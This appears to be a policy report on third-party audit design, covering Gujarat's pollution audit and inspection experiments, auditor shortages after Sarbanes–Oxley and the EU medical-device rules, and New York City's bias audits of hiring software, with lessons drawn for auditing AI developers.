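The experiment tested the changes together, so the 80% fall in false readings can't be attributed to any one of them. For example, no group of plants had an assigned auditor but paid the fee itself, and none had back-checks without an assigned auditor.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and J-PAL reports that they were more accurate at plants with reformed audits than at plants that had hired them. The reform therefore did more than attract better or richer auditors. However, these auditors received nearly twice the usual fee for the reformed audits, enough to pay for every test, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from independence and how much from adequate pay.

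Accuracy pay began a year after the other changes, but comparing the two years would not isolate its effect. By then the auditors also had a year's experience of back-checks and had seen that the researchers were serious about them.

The parts are likely to work better in combination. Duflo and colleagues argue that an assigned auditor gains less from pleasing the plant, so a smaller reward is enough to keep the auditor honest. But an assigned auditor on a flat fee could still save money by skipping the plant visit, as in the earlier example, and only the back-checks would reveal it. Duflo and colleagues also advise against combining very rare back-checks with very harsh penalties, and favour moderate levels of both. When there are few back-checks, it costs less to bribe the people who carry them out, and each bribe is worth more because a few samples determine whether an auditor is penalised.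 A law that copied the common fund but left out the back-checks would rely on a design that the researchers never tested.

### Extra inspections by lot

The inspection experiment dealt with the board's own inspectors. India's environment ministry and the board had set minimum numbers of inspections for polluting plants, but the board had too few inspectors to meet them, so inspectors chose which plants to visit. In 2008, about two in five of the plants that later took part in the experiment received fewer inspections than required.

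The sample was 960 heavily polluting plants in the districts of Ahmedabad, Surat and Valsad, including all 473 from the audit experiment. The researchers assigned half of the 960 to receive extra inspections. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, each of these plants would get one inspection in the first quarter of the year and have a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three a year. The draw did not take suspected pollution into account. Pairs of engineers and scientists, many recently retired from the board, carried out the inspections.

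The researchers split each group from the audit experiment about evenly between ordinary and extra inspections, so neither experiment could distort the other's results. They also kept the board's enforcement officials from knowing which reports came from plants with extra inspections. Duflo and colleagues later found no sign that these officials had treated similar findings differently at plants with ordinary and extra inspections.

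The table gives the results from an early analysis by Duflo and colleagues. All figures except those for inspections are totals per plant over the experiment.

| | Plants with extra inspections | Other plants |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections per year | 3.14 | 1.39 |
| Citations for violations | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Warnings of closure | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Closure orders | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Water or electricity cut off | 0.042 | 0.040 |

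At the plants with extra inspections, citations more than doubled and warnings nearly doubled, but costly penalties rose little or not at all, and the differences in those penalties could be due to chance. Average pollution at these plants was about 0.10 standard deviations lower. This is half the effect of the audit reform, and the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by 3.7 percentage points, which is weak evidence of an improvement. The share below two, five or ten times the limit did not detectably change. The additional inspections therefore seem to have brought some plants that were just over the limit into compliance without changing the worst polluters, whereas the audit reform mainly affected the worst polluters. Near the end of the experiment, the board also sent some plants a letter reminding them of their obligations,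 but it had no measurable effect.

An inspection hurts a polluter only if it sets off a longer process. In one case, the board inspected a plant in September 2008 and the following January ordered it to close. The plant installed pollution-control equipment 16 days later. Inspectors returned twice within about a week, and in May the board issued another closure order. The plant then changed its production process, and in June the board reinspected it and let it reopen. Most cases ended much sooner. At plants without extra inspections, officials dropped the matter about 83% of the times it was their turn to act. They were less likely to drop it when the pollution reading was more extreme, so a visit to a mildly polluting plant seldom led to anything costly.

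### What inspectors' own choices were worth

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) attribute the weak results to which plants received the extra visits. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the board chose itself. To separate the effect of making more visits from the effect of choosing plants less well, the researchers modeled how the board selects plants and how plants respond.

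In the model, a plant's pollution P depends on several things:

log P = a + bX + cR + u + v.

X is the plant's visible features, such as its size and industry, and R is 1 if the plant runs its pollution-control equipment and 0 if it does not. The coefficient c is negative because the equipment reduces pollution. The remaining differences between plants are u, which the board can observe before an inspection, and v, which it cannot. The board's knowledge is the share of this remaining variation that it can observe, Var(u) / (Var(u) + Var(v)).

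A plant runs its pollution-control equipment if the penalties it expects to avoid exceed the running cost. The board has a fixed number of inspections and tries to use them to cut total pollution as much as possible. There are two reasons to visit the plants that look dirtiest. These plants face larger penalties, so they have more reason to run the equipment, and because the equipment removes a proportion of a plant's pollution, it removes more at a dirty plant. But running costs vary, so a board that concentrates on a few very dirty plants will miss moderately dirty ones that could clean up cheaply.

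The balance between these considerations depends on how much the board knows. In simulations with 900 plants and about 1.5 inspections per plant, Duflo and colleagues varied the observable share from 15% to 60%. When the board could observe little, it did best to concentrate inspections on the few plants with the most alarming signs. With better information, it did best to spread inspections more widely, because it could also trust moderate signs.

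Duflo and colleagues fitted the model to the data from Gujarat and found that the board targeted its visits aggressively. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The researchers estimate that the inspections for which the board chose the plants reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

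Rough arithmetic shows how this could produce the disappointing result. Suppose a random inspection prevents 1 unit of pollution and one chosen by the board prevents 3. An ordinary plant, with 1.39 chosen inspections a year, would prevent about 4.2 units. A plant with an additional 1.75 random inspections would prevent about 5.9, so it would have 126% more inspections but prevent only 42% more pollution. These figures treat every inspection of a given kind as equally useful, which is surely too simple.

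The threefold advantage comes from a simulation that assumes the board was trying to reduce pollution. Inspectors with a free choice of plants could also favour those that pay bribes. But separate evidence indicates that they knew where the pollution was. The researchers never gave the board the readings from their 2011 survey, yet in the following year plants with readings at least five times the limit received about 0.67 more inspections than compliant plants with similar visible features, against an average of about 1.4. Differences in the board's own recent readings did not explain the gap. Inspectors apparently had other information, perhaps from complaints or from what they could see and smell from the road.

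Even so, Duflo and colleagues describe the board's information about pollution as poor, and conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The board should have learned which plants were dirty from the private audits studied in the other experiment, but the auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulates when 59% were. These false reports made it harder for inspectors to choose the right plants to visit. Honest audits of every plant could, in principle, guide a small number of government inspections.

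Nobody tested that combination. At the plants that had both reforms, the extra inspections were assigned by lottery, regardless of what the audits had found. These plants had about the same share of compliant readings as plants with only one of the reforms, although this estimate is imprecise.

The inspection experiment also tested mandatory visits under better conditions than many laws provide, because the researchers paid for the additional visits and inspectors kept the ones they had chosen themselves. A legal minimum without new money would force inspectors to move visits from the dirtiest plants to cleaner ones. If the threefold estimate is about right, assigning all the board's visits at random would lose about two-thirds of the abatement they achieved. The quota example involves the same kind of loss, though its cause is a preference for short visits rather than visits to the wrong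 plants.

### The state's new audit rules

In January 2015 the board issued new guidelines based on the audit experiment, according to *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, a summary from the International Growth Centre, which supported the research. The guidelines provided for assigning auditors to companies at random and having independent technical staff randomly check the auditors' reports. They also ended negotiation over fees, either by paying auditors from a central pool or fixing the fee according to the work needed.

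The fixed-fee option is less demanding than the experiment's common fund, since a plant might still pay its auditor directly. Duflo and colleagues had recommended similar changes and thought the board could manage them easily, because it could assign auditors with a spreadsheet and already charged plants for taking samples. Neither the recommendations nor the summary of the new rules included accuracy pay. The experiments had ended by then, so they do not measure how well the rules worked once officials ran the system without the researchers.

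The board's early involvement seems to have helped. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funded the audit experiment, notes in its brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the board approved the changes under study and had people on the study team. The evidence of false reporting was also easy to turn into specific reforms.

### From factories to AI developers

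Greenstone told Dizikes (2013), in *Unique study reduces pollution in India*, that it would be a mistake to treat American companies' financial reports as if they were pollution reports in Gujarat. But he thought the underlying flaw was the same, because in both cases the auditor's income comes from a company with a stake in the result. This is also true when AI developers hire their own auditors. The remedies are harder to apply to AI, because they relied on features of Gujarat's system that AI auditing mostly lacks.

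Gujarat had hundreds of similar plants and enough certified auditors to serve them. Any team could use the standard procedures at any plant, so assigning auditors at random had little downside. A frontier AI developer may need an auditor who knows its type of model, has secure facilities and has not recently worked for it or a rival. If only three firms qualify and two have conflicts of interest, only one can be chosen. Random assignment also makes it harder for auditors to learn about a complicated company over several years. Dizikes reports that the economist Andrew Metrick suggested a compromise in which auditors are assigned at random but for a longer period, such as five years. That would suit AI developers better than a new draw every year, though it would give the auditor more time to become friendly with the company.

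A small market may make the conflict of interest worse. If honest reporting lost them one client, a Gujarat team with 15 clients would lose about 7% of its work, while an AI auditor with four would lose a quarter. Concern for reputation may partly offset this pressure. Duflo and colleagues suspect that misreporting is less of a problem at Gujarat's largest polluters, whose auditors are mostly non-profit institutions with more of a reputation to protect, although they have no data on those audits. A well-known AI auditor might also be careful to protect its reputation, but a new firm that depends on one developer for most of its income probably would not.

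Back-checks are also much less effective when there are few audits. With 45 visits a year and a 20% back-check rate, a Gujarat team that regularly made up its readings could be sure of being caught. At the same rate, an AI auditor that does one frontier audit a year would wait five years on average for a back-check. A regulator would have to back-check nearly every frontier audit or repeat a sample of the tests within each. Repeating a sample would cost less, but it could still take up the time of other specialists, from a pool of only a few hundred.

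Some AI tests are easy to repeat. A developer can store an exact copy of a model, and another auditor can run the same test on it weeks later, while the smoke from a chimney will have changed. But much of an AI audit consists of judgements. Illinois will require auditors to say whether a developer has substantially complied with its obligations, and two honest auditors could reach different answers from the same records. If auditors were paid for agreeing with the back-checker, they might start to predict the back-checker's opinion instead of giving their own. Paying for accuracy is therefore safer for numerical results than for judgements.

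The evidence of cheating in Gujarat also depended on many readings and a clear legal limit. A handful of reports a year from frontier developers would be too few to reveal a suspicious cluster just below a danger threshold. Testing the auditors directly might work better for AI. Duflo and colleagues discuss a proposal by the economist David Rahman to change the facts secretly and see whether the monitor notices, as a shop owner might slip an extra $20 into the till to see whether the cashier reports it. They consider this impractical for factories, because the regulator would have to encourage some of them to pollute more. With a developer's help, a regulator could plant a flaw in a copy of an AI model and check whether the auditor finds it, without putting the public at risk.

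Truthful reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because plants expected the board to act on them. In the year before the experiments, the board had issued roughly one closure order for every 13 plants in the inspection sample. Some proposals for AI audits would also pay auditors from a common fund, but that would protect only the honesty of the report. An honest report may change as little as a false one if the regulator has neither the staff to read it nor penalties that a large developer would notice.

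The case for letting inspectors choose their targets applies only partly to AI. There are only a few frontier developers, so the main choice is what to examine at each one. Gujarat's inspectors knew their plants from long experience and had several signs of pollution to guide them. A new AI agency would start with much less information. According to the simulations, an agency with poor information should concentrate on the strongest warning signs it has. It also needs to learn whether those signs predict real problems, and choosing a modest share of its examinations at random would help it do so. In Gujarat, random visits showed how much better the inspectors' own choices had been.

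## Company accounts and medical devices: mandates that outran the supply of auditors

Gujarat had plenty of auditors, but in two other fields lawmakers raised the demand for private audits faster than the supply could grow. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 expanded the audits of US listed companies just as one of the five largest accounting firms was collapsing. A 2017 EU regulation tightened the rules for certifying medical devices and made it harder to qualify as a certifier. In both fields the company chooses and pays the auditor, but the auditor can turn the company away.

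### What an audit fee has to cover

In 1980 the accounting scholar Dan Simunic published a model of audit fees that much later research builds on. In a competitive market, he argued, the fee F equals the auditor's expected costs:

F = cq + E(d)E(θ).

Here q is the amount of audit work and c is the cost of each unit, including a normal profit. E(d) is the expected loss to people who rely on the accounts, and E(θ) is the share of that loss the auditor expects to pay.

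Auditing a simple company might take 100 days at $4,000 a day, or $400,000. If the company's expected losses are $10 million and the auditor can expect to pay 2% of them, that adds $200,000, for a fee of $600,000. A riskier company might need 250 days, or $1 million, and have expected losses of $40 million. If the auditor can expect to pay 2.5% of those, that adds another $1 million, and the fee would be $2 million. Each fee covers the full cost of its audit, so the auditor has no reason to prefer the simple company.

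The model also predicts how thorough an audit will be. Extra work lowers the auditor's expected liability, so the auditor adds days until another day would cost more than it saves. The auditor ignores losses that nobody can make it pay for, so this incentive to be thorough largely disappears when an audit mainly protects members of the public who could not sue the auditor.

Auditors therefore prefer clients that are cheap to audit only when fees cannot make up for the extra work or risk of taking on others. The fee may be fixed, as in the earlier flat-fee example. An auditor short of trained staff has to turn some companies away even if all of them would cover their costs, and will tend to keep those that pay the most per hour of staff time. A firm can also charge enough to cover an average level of lawsuits, but no realistic fee covers the risk of a lawsuit or prosecution that would put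 it out of business.

### Low bids for the first year

In 1981 Linda DeAngelo, another accounting scholar, explained why an auditor might accept a first-year fee below cost. A new auditor needs extra time to learn the client's business, and changing auditors also takes the client time and money. The existing auditor can therefore charge a little more than its costs without losing the client to a rival. Firms competing for a new client expect these later profits and give them up in advance by cutting the first-year fee.

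Suppose a routine audit costs the auditor $400,000, the first audit of a client costs $150,000 more, and the auditor can charge $450,000 a year from the second year on. In years two to five it would earn $200,000 above its costs. Ignoring interest, it could bid $350,000 for a first audit that costs it $550,000 and still break even after five years. The first fee would be 22% below the later ones. The research overview *Audit fee econometrical models* cites two studies of US audits between 1979 and 1995 that put the actual discount at 24%.

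Regulators have worried that auditors who charge low initial fees will skip necessary work. DeAngelo worried instead about the later profits, which an auditor who upsets the client stands to lose. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) tested whether local audit offices were softer on their larger clients and found the opposite. Among companies in possible financial distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive. Larger clients in general also had smaller accruals, the accounting estimates that managers can use to flatter profits, plausibly because a mistake at a large client exposes the auditor to larger claims and more damage to its reputation. But these averages can hide disastrous exceptions, such as Arthur Andersen's work for the energy company Enron. The accounting firm earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for services other than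 the audit.

### Arthur Andersen and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. In June 2002 a jury convicted its auditor, Andersen, of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. More than 1,000 listed companies had to find a new auditor, according to GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008). Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the "Big Four", were left with most of the market.

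The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, passed by Congress in July 2002, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set standards for auditors and inspect their work, and barred auditors from selling audit clients services such as bookkeeping. Section 404 required auditors to report on a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. Companies with at least $75 million of stock in public hands had to comply for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004. The final auditing standard for this work was approved only in June 2004.

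The new audits were expensive, especially for small companies. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2006), a report on smaller listed companies, compared the fees of companies that had complied with section 404 in 2004. Those with a market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 for every $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid $0.13. Only 66 of the 2,263 companies in the smaller group had complied by then, and they paid $0.35 more per $100 of revenue than those that had not.

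*Was it market power or Sarbanes-Oxley*, by Schwartz and Evans, found that the extra demand created by the act raised audit fees much more than market concentration did. Concentration, which could have let the Big Four charge more once there was one fewer large firm, raised fees only for the biggest clients. The study examined several thousand companies from 2000 to 2006 and used differences between industries and over time to separate the two causes.

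### Which clients the largest firms dropped

Higher fees did not fully resolve the shortage. The largest firms told GAO that they lacked the staff to keep all their clients and that risk was a significant factor in deciding which ones to keep. Their resignations tripled between 2001 and 2004, and about 75% of the companies they dropped in 2004 had annual revenues under $100 million. Other small companies left because they could not afford the new fees or did not want to pay them.

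The table, from GAO's figures, gives the share and number of companies that the Big Four audited.

| Company's annual revenue | 2002 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 44% (1,606) | 22% (794) |
| $100 million to $500 million | 90% (1,190) | 71% (907) |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 95% (498) | 92% (516) |
| Over $1 billion | 98% (1,211) | 98% (1,513) |

The Big Four had 812 fewer clients in the smallest group but 302 more in the largest. They kept the most expensive audits and gave up small clients, whereas a quota encourages auditors to choose cheap audits. If frontier AI developers can outbid smaller companies for scarce auditors, a shortage under a hired-auditor law may also leave the smaller companies waiting.

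Most of the small companies found another auditor. Between January 2003 and June 2007, 1,863 companies left a Big Four firm. Of these, 561 moved to another Big Four firm, 560 to a midsize firm (one of the next four largest) and 742 to a smaller one. Average revenues were about $1.7 billion for companies that moved to another Big Four firm, $170 million for those that moved to a midsize firm and $61 million for those that moved to a smaller one.

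Small clients paid high audit fees for their size. Companies that moved from the Big Four to the smallest group of auditors paid average fees equal to about 0.37% of average revenue, three times the ratio for companies that moved between Big Four firms. But their average fee was only about $228,000, compared with $2 million for the larger companies that moved within the Big Four.

*Local and regional audit firms and the market for SEC audits* (Read, Rama and Raghunandan, 2004) recounts that auditors had warned Congress and regulators that the new rules would drive many local and regional firms out of SEC audits. Some small firms left or merged, but GAO found that other firms took on their clients and that small companies could still get the audits they needed. Investors also seem to have become more comfortable with small auditors. *Market reaction to auditor switching from Big 4 to third-tier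 small accounting* reports that share prices responded more favourably to switches from Big 4 to small auditors after the new controls and inspections began.

### Risk, staff time and clients' own preferences

Among companies that left a large audit firm in 2003 and 2004, GAO found that those with problems were more likely to move to a midsize or small one. The share that did so was 92% for companies whose auditors had doubted their survival, 81% for those with accounting problems such as corrected accounts or a regulator's investigation, and 63% for those with no such warning signs. These figures do not account for company size, which may explain part of the difference because troubled companies are often small.

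Resignations show more clearly what auditors wanted, because the auditor ends the relationship. In *Resignations by the big 4 and the market for audit services*, Rama and Read (2006) found that the Big Four resigned from more clients in 2003 than in 2001, and that the clients they dropped in 2003 were in better financial health than those dropped in 2001. They conclude that auditors had become more cautious. But a staff shortage could produce the same pattern, since a firm that must drop more clients will run out of obviously risky ones and start dropping sounder companies.

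Clients who lost their auditor also had less bargaining power. In 2001, companies that moved from a Big Four firm to a smaller one after their auditor resigned received a significant discount, but by 2003 this discount had disappeared.

Landsman, Nelson and Rountree (2009), in *Auditor switches in the pre- and post-Enron eras*, tried to separate risk from poor matches between auditors and clients, such as a small, simple company with a Big Four auditor. They found that poor matches mattered more after Enron, while sensitivity to risk did not increase. This supports the view that the largest firms were rearranging their clients to make the best use of scarce staff. Many companies close their books in December, so their audits fall in the same busy season. Pitman (2013), in *Auditor workload compression and busy season portfolio changes*, found that local offices of the largest firms were more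 likely to change their busy-season clients when more of their work fell in that season.

Some of the movement came from clients. *Long term trends in Auditor Choice*, which covers 2000 to 2015, models a company that leaves the Big Four when the extra fee exceeds the value it places on having such an auditor. The companies with the largest increases in the extra fee were less likely to leave, the opposite of what the model predicts if that value had stayed the same. The pattern held when clients dismissed their auditors, but not when auditors resigned. The study concludes that many companies had come to value a Big Four audit less, while those that still valued it paid more and stayed.

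That evidence is indirect because the study measures the extra fee as the part that a statistical model of audit fees cannot explain, which may include charges for additional work at complicated companies. Such companies would pay more and have fewer alternatives even if their opinion of the Big Four had not changed. Together, the studies point to staff shortages and changing client preferences as well as risk, and none of them shows a general preference for cheap audits.

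### Shallower audits and narrower mandates

A shortage of auditors can also make the audits that go ahead less thorough. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015), in *Consequences of Audit Office Reputation Shocks*, studied local audit offices that gained or lost a major client. The quality of reported earnings at an office's other clients in the same industry fell after a gain and rose after a loss, when the office had staff to spare. They found no effect on clients in other industries or at the firm's other offices, which suggests that the shortage was of local staff who knew the industry. An AI auditor with three experts on biological risks could have the same problem if it took on another large developer, however many other staff it employed.

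In the first year of section 404, the audit oversight board also found that some audits were less effective and efficient than they should have been, because auditors had little time and too few staff experienced in testing controls. It later concluded that auditors were spending time on details unlikely to affect the accounts. In 2007 it replaced the original standard with one intended to focus the work and reduce its cost.

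The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, also narrowed coverage by repeatedly postponing section 404 for companies with less than $75 million of stock in public hands, about 60% of registered companies. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's report on internal controls, though they still need an ordinary audit. Some companies avoided the rules by leaving the public market. The number leaving rose from 143 in 2001 to 245 in 2004, although this was only about 2% of listed companies and many also gave other reasons.

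The largest companies kept their auditors but had little choice. In GAO's survey, 82% of large companies said they could choose from three or fewer firms. Independence rules could narrow that choice further, because certain services disqualify a firm from auditing the company that buys them, and 96% of large companies bought some non-audit service from a Big Four firm. Some companies avoided buying such services from one of the four to keep it available as an alternative auditor. AI developers may have to do the same if the few firms able to audit them also sell them safety testing or advice.

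New competitors were slow to appear. More than 70% of the midsize and smaller accounting firms in the survey were not trying to win large clients, and firms cited finding staff most often as an obstacle to growth. With so few large auditors, the authorities also have to consider the consequences of punishing one severely. GAO described proposals to cap auditors' liability, or to penalise the responsible partners instead of the whole firm. Either measure could prevent another collapse but would weaken the incentive to do careful work.

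### How the audit oversight board picks audits to review

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires the board to inspect a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. The board began with limited inspections of the largest firms in 2003 and has fully inspected firms of all sizes since 2004. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through fees, so the auditors it inspects do not choose or hire the inspectors.

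Inspectors review a selection of each firm's audits, and usually only parts of each one. They choose most audits by risk, based on factors such as the company's size and industry, difficult accounting questions and the auditor's past performance, and some at random. The firm has no say in the selection. The inspectors examine the auditor's records and question its staff but, unlike the back-checkers in Gujarat, do not normally repeat the measurements at the company.

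In 2023 the board's inspectors found that, in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. A poorly supported opinion can still be correct, so this figure is not the share of companies with false accounts. It is also not the failure rate for all audits, because the inspectors look mostly at risky ones.

Because the board decides how often to inspect auditors by their number of clients, a risky company that moves from a Big Four firm to a small one may go from an auditor inspected every year to one inspected every third year. A new AI regulator could avoid this by basing inspection frequency on the risk of the systems each auditor examines.

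### Medical-device certification in the EU

For most medical devices in the EU's lowest risk class, the manufacturer can itself declare that the device meets the rules. Riskier devices need a certificate from a notified body, a usually private organisation that a national authority has approved to certify devices. The manufacturer chooses the body and pays its fees.

Confidence in notified bodies fell after the discovery in 2010 that the French company PIP had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. A German notified body had certified PIP's quality system. Authorities tightened their supervision of these bodies, and the number covering medical devices fell from about 80 in the early 2010s to fewer than 60 by 2017.

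The 2017 Medical Device Regulation then made every certifier apply again under stricter rules. It also required new certificates for devices already on the market and more clinical evidence from their manufacturers. Certifiers must visit each manufacturer at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. A lead auditor generally may not help audit the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years. Each requirement has a reasonable purpose, but together they increased the work for a shrinking group of certifiers.

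Only about 20 notified bodies had approval when the regulation took effect in May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic. In a January 2023 proposal to amend the regulation, the European Commission reported that manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications by October 2022 and that notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. More than 21,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024. At their existing pace, the notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new certificates by May 2024.

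Small manufacturers and first-time applicants seem to have had the most trouble finding a notified body to certify their devices. In August 2022 the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of the national authorities, urged notified bodies to reserve capacity for them. A manufacturer with many devices offers a notified body years of work, so the bodies may have had the same reasons as the Big Four to favour large clients. Many manufacturers also added to the delay by applying late or sending incomplete documents.

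In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others. To qualify, a manufacturer generally had to apply by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by that September. Setting an earlier deadline for the riskiest devices was a form of risk-based selection, and the conditions stopped companies from just waiting. But the extension let devices stay on the market for years without a review under the stricter rules.

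Demand for auditors rose even more for diagnostic tests. The Commission estimated that only about 8% of these tests had needed a notified body under the old rules, compared with about 80% under a separate 2017 regulation. By October 2021 only six bodies had approval to certify them. The EU has since extended the deadlines more than once, and they now run from the end of 2027, for the highest-risk tests, to the end of 2029.

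Notified bodies set their own fees, so a price cap did not cause the backlog. Higher fees could attract new bodies only slowly, because each had to recruit specialists and then pass a long official assessment. By 2025 there were about 50 bodies for medical devices, more than twice as many as in 2021.

### Certification bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires notified bodies to check some of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it lets the developers of most such systems, including those for hiring and credit decisions, check their own compliance. Developers of certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people from their faces, need a notified body if they have not fully applied the official technical standards. When AI is part of a product that already needs outside certification, the product's usual certifier also checks the act's AI requirements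 during the same procedure.

The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the act lists, including biometrics, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. When the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, it cited late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the authorities and certification bodies.

Postponement gives certifiers time to hire and train people, but the new deadlines fall close to those for medical devices. A notified body that certifies devices containing AI may have to take on the new AI checks while it is still certifying older devices due by the end of 2027 and 2028.

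## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

In New York City, each employer decides for itself whether its hiring software needs a bias audit, and very few have published one. This differs from the problem in accounting and medical devices, where companies knew they needed an auditor but some had trouble finding one.

The City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. It bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. After two delays, the department set enforcement to begin on July 5, 2023, CIO Dive reported.

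### Which tools need an audit

The law applies to software that uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a simple output about a candidate, such as a score or ranking. It applies only if the output also "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" human judgement. Under the department's rules, an output does so only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

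Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses a tool as well as on what the tool does. If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and experience 25%, the tool needs an audit because the score counts for more than any other factor. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the tool no longer needs an audit, even though the software is the same. Many employers probably have no written weights at all, which makes it even easier for them to interpret the test in their own favour.

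The employer makes this judgement, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it. Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes*, an article from a law firm that represents employers, explains that employers can properly treat themselves as exempt if human managers play the predominant role. The software's vendor doesn't have to arrange an audit, partly because the city has little power over companies based elsewhere.

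*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on 46 public comments on the draft rules and interviews with 17 auditors and other experts. Vendors asked for narrower definitions and more exceptions. Civil society groups wanted the department to drop the "substantially assist" test because they expected employers to use it to declare themselves exempt. The department kept the test. The definition also leaves out programs whose weights a person sets by hand, even if that person chose them in order to discriminate.

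### Who counts as independent

An auditor cannot have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The department's rules also exclude anyone who helped build, sell or use the tool, and anyone who works for the employer or the vendor during the audit. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and the city does not license auditors or inspect their work.

The people Groves and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what independence allows. Some thought an auditor could also advise the client on how to reduce bias, while others cited the Sarbanes–Oxley Act's limits on non-audit services. Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with. They also reported that some employers had conducted early audits in-house, reasoning that another department was independent enough, which is hard to reconcile with the rules.

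### What the audit calculates

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor works out what share of each group moves forward. Dividing a group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group gives its impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the software advances 400 men and 300 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for each racial or ethnic group and for each combination of race and sex.

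US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. In this example, the software would have to advance another 20 women to reach 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool that scores 0.75 as long as the employer publishes the result. Using the tool may still break other laws against discrimination.

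Some tools score each candidate and let the employer choose the cut-off. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This comparison can hide a large gap among the top candidates. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 52% of the men and 48% of the women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, and that tenth contains 12% of the men but 8% of the women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.67.

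### A cheap audit with a narrow scope

Once the auditor has a list of applicants with their sex, race and results, the required calculations are mostly division. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe how their auditing firm, Eticas, turned the law's minimum tests into a software tool. Two of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed said that helping companies prepare for audits and improve their use of AI paid better than the audits themselves, which a client may need only once a year.

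A fixed calculation makes results easier to compare, and several auditors welcomed a compulsory standard measure. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024), a policy paper based on the same interviews, counts the standard test among the law's few successes. But the test also gives auditors who want to compete on price little reason to do anything beyond it.

The required audit does not examine whether a tool's scores predict how well people will do the job. A tool that scored applicants at random would be useless for choosing staff, but it would select similar shares of every large group and so have impact ratios close to 1. The auditor also does not have to check for bias by age, disability or religion. In 2023 a company paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants, a bias that an audit under Local Law 144 would not have had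 to measure.

Even the figures for race and sex may be a poor guide to how an employer's tool works in practice. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected 44 audit reports published between July 2023 and November 2024, covering 116 audits. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in some cases the auditor had made up the scores with a random-number function. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish a report that contains little information about its own applicants.

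In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has a known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants have not stated their group, the group's true selection rate lies between two extremes:

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x).

At the lower extreme, all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them all, while at the upper extreme it selected them all. Suppose another 200 applicants in the earlier example did not state their sex. If all 200 were women, the selection rate for women could be from 25% to about 42%. With the men's rate still at 40%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.63 or as high as 1.04.

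Calculated this way, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. It is very unlikely that all the missing applicants belong to one group, and if they resemble the known applicants, the share falls to 28%. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native Americans and Pacific Islanders from the results.

### The search for published audits

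In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues organised 155 Cornell University students to search for audits as a job seeker would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, drawn at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

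| Employers searched | Number | Audit reports found | Notices to applicants found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open in New York City | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

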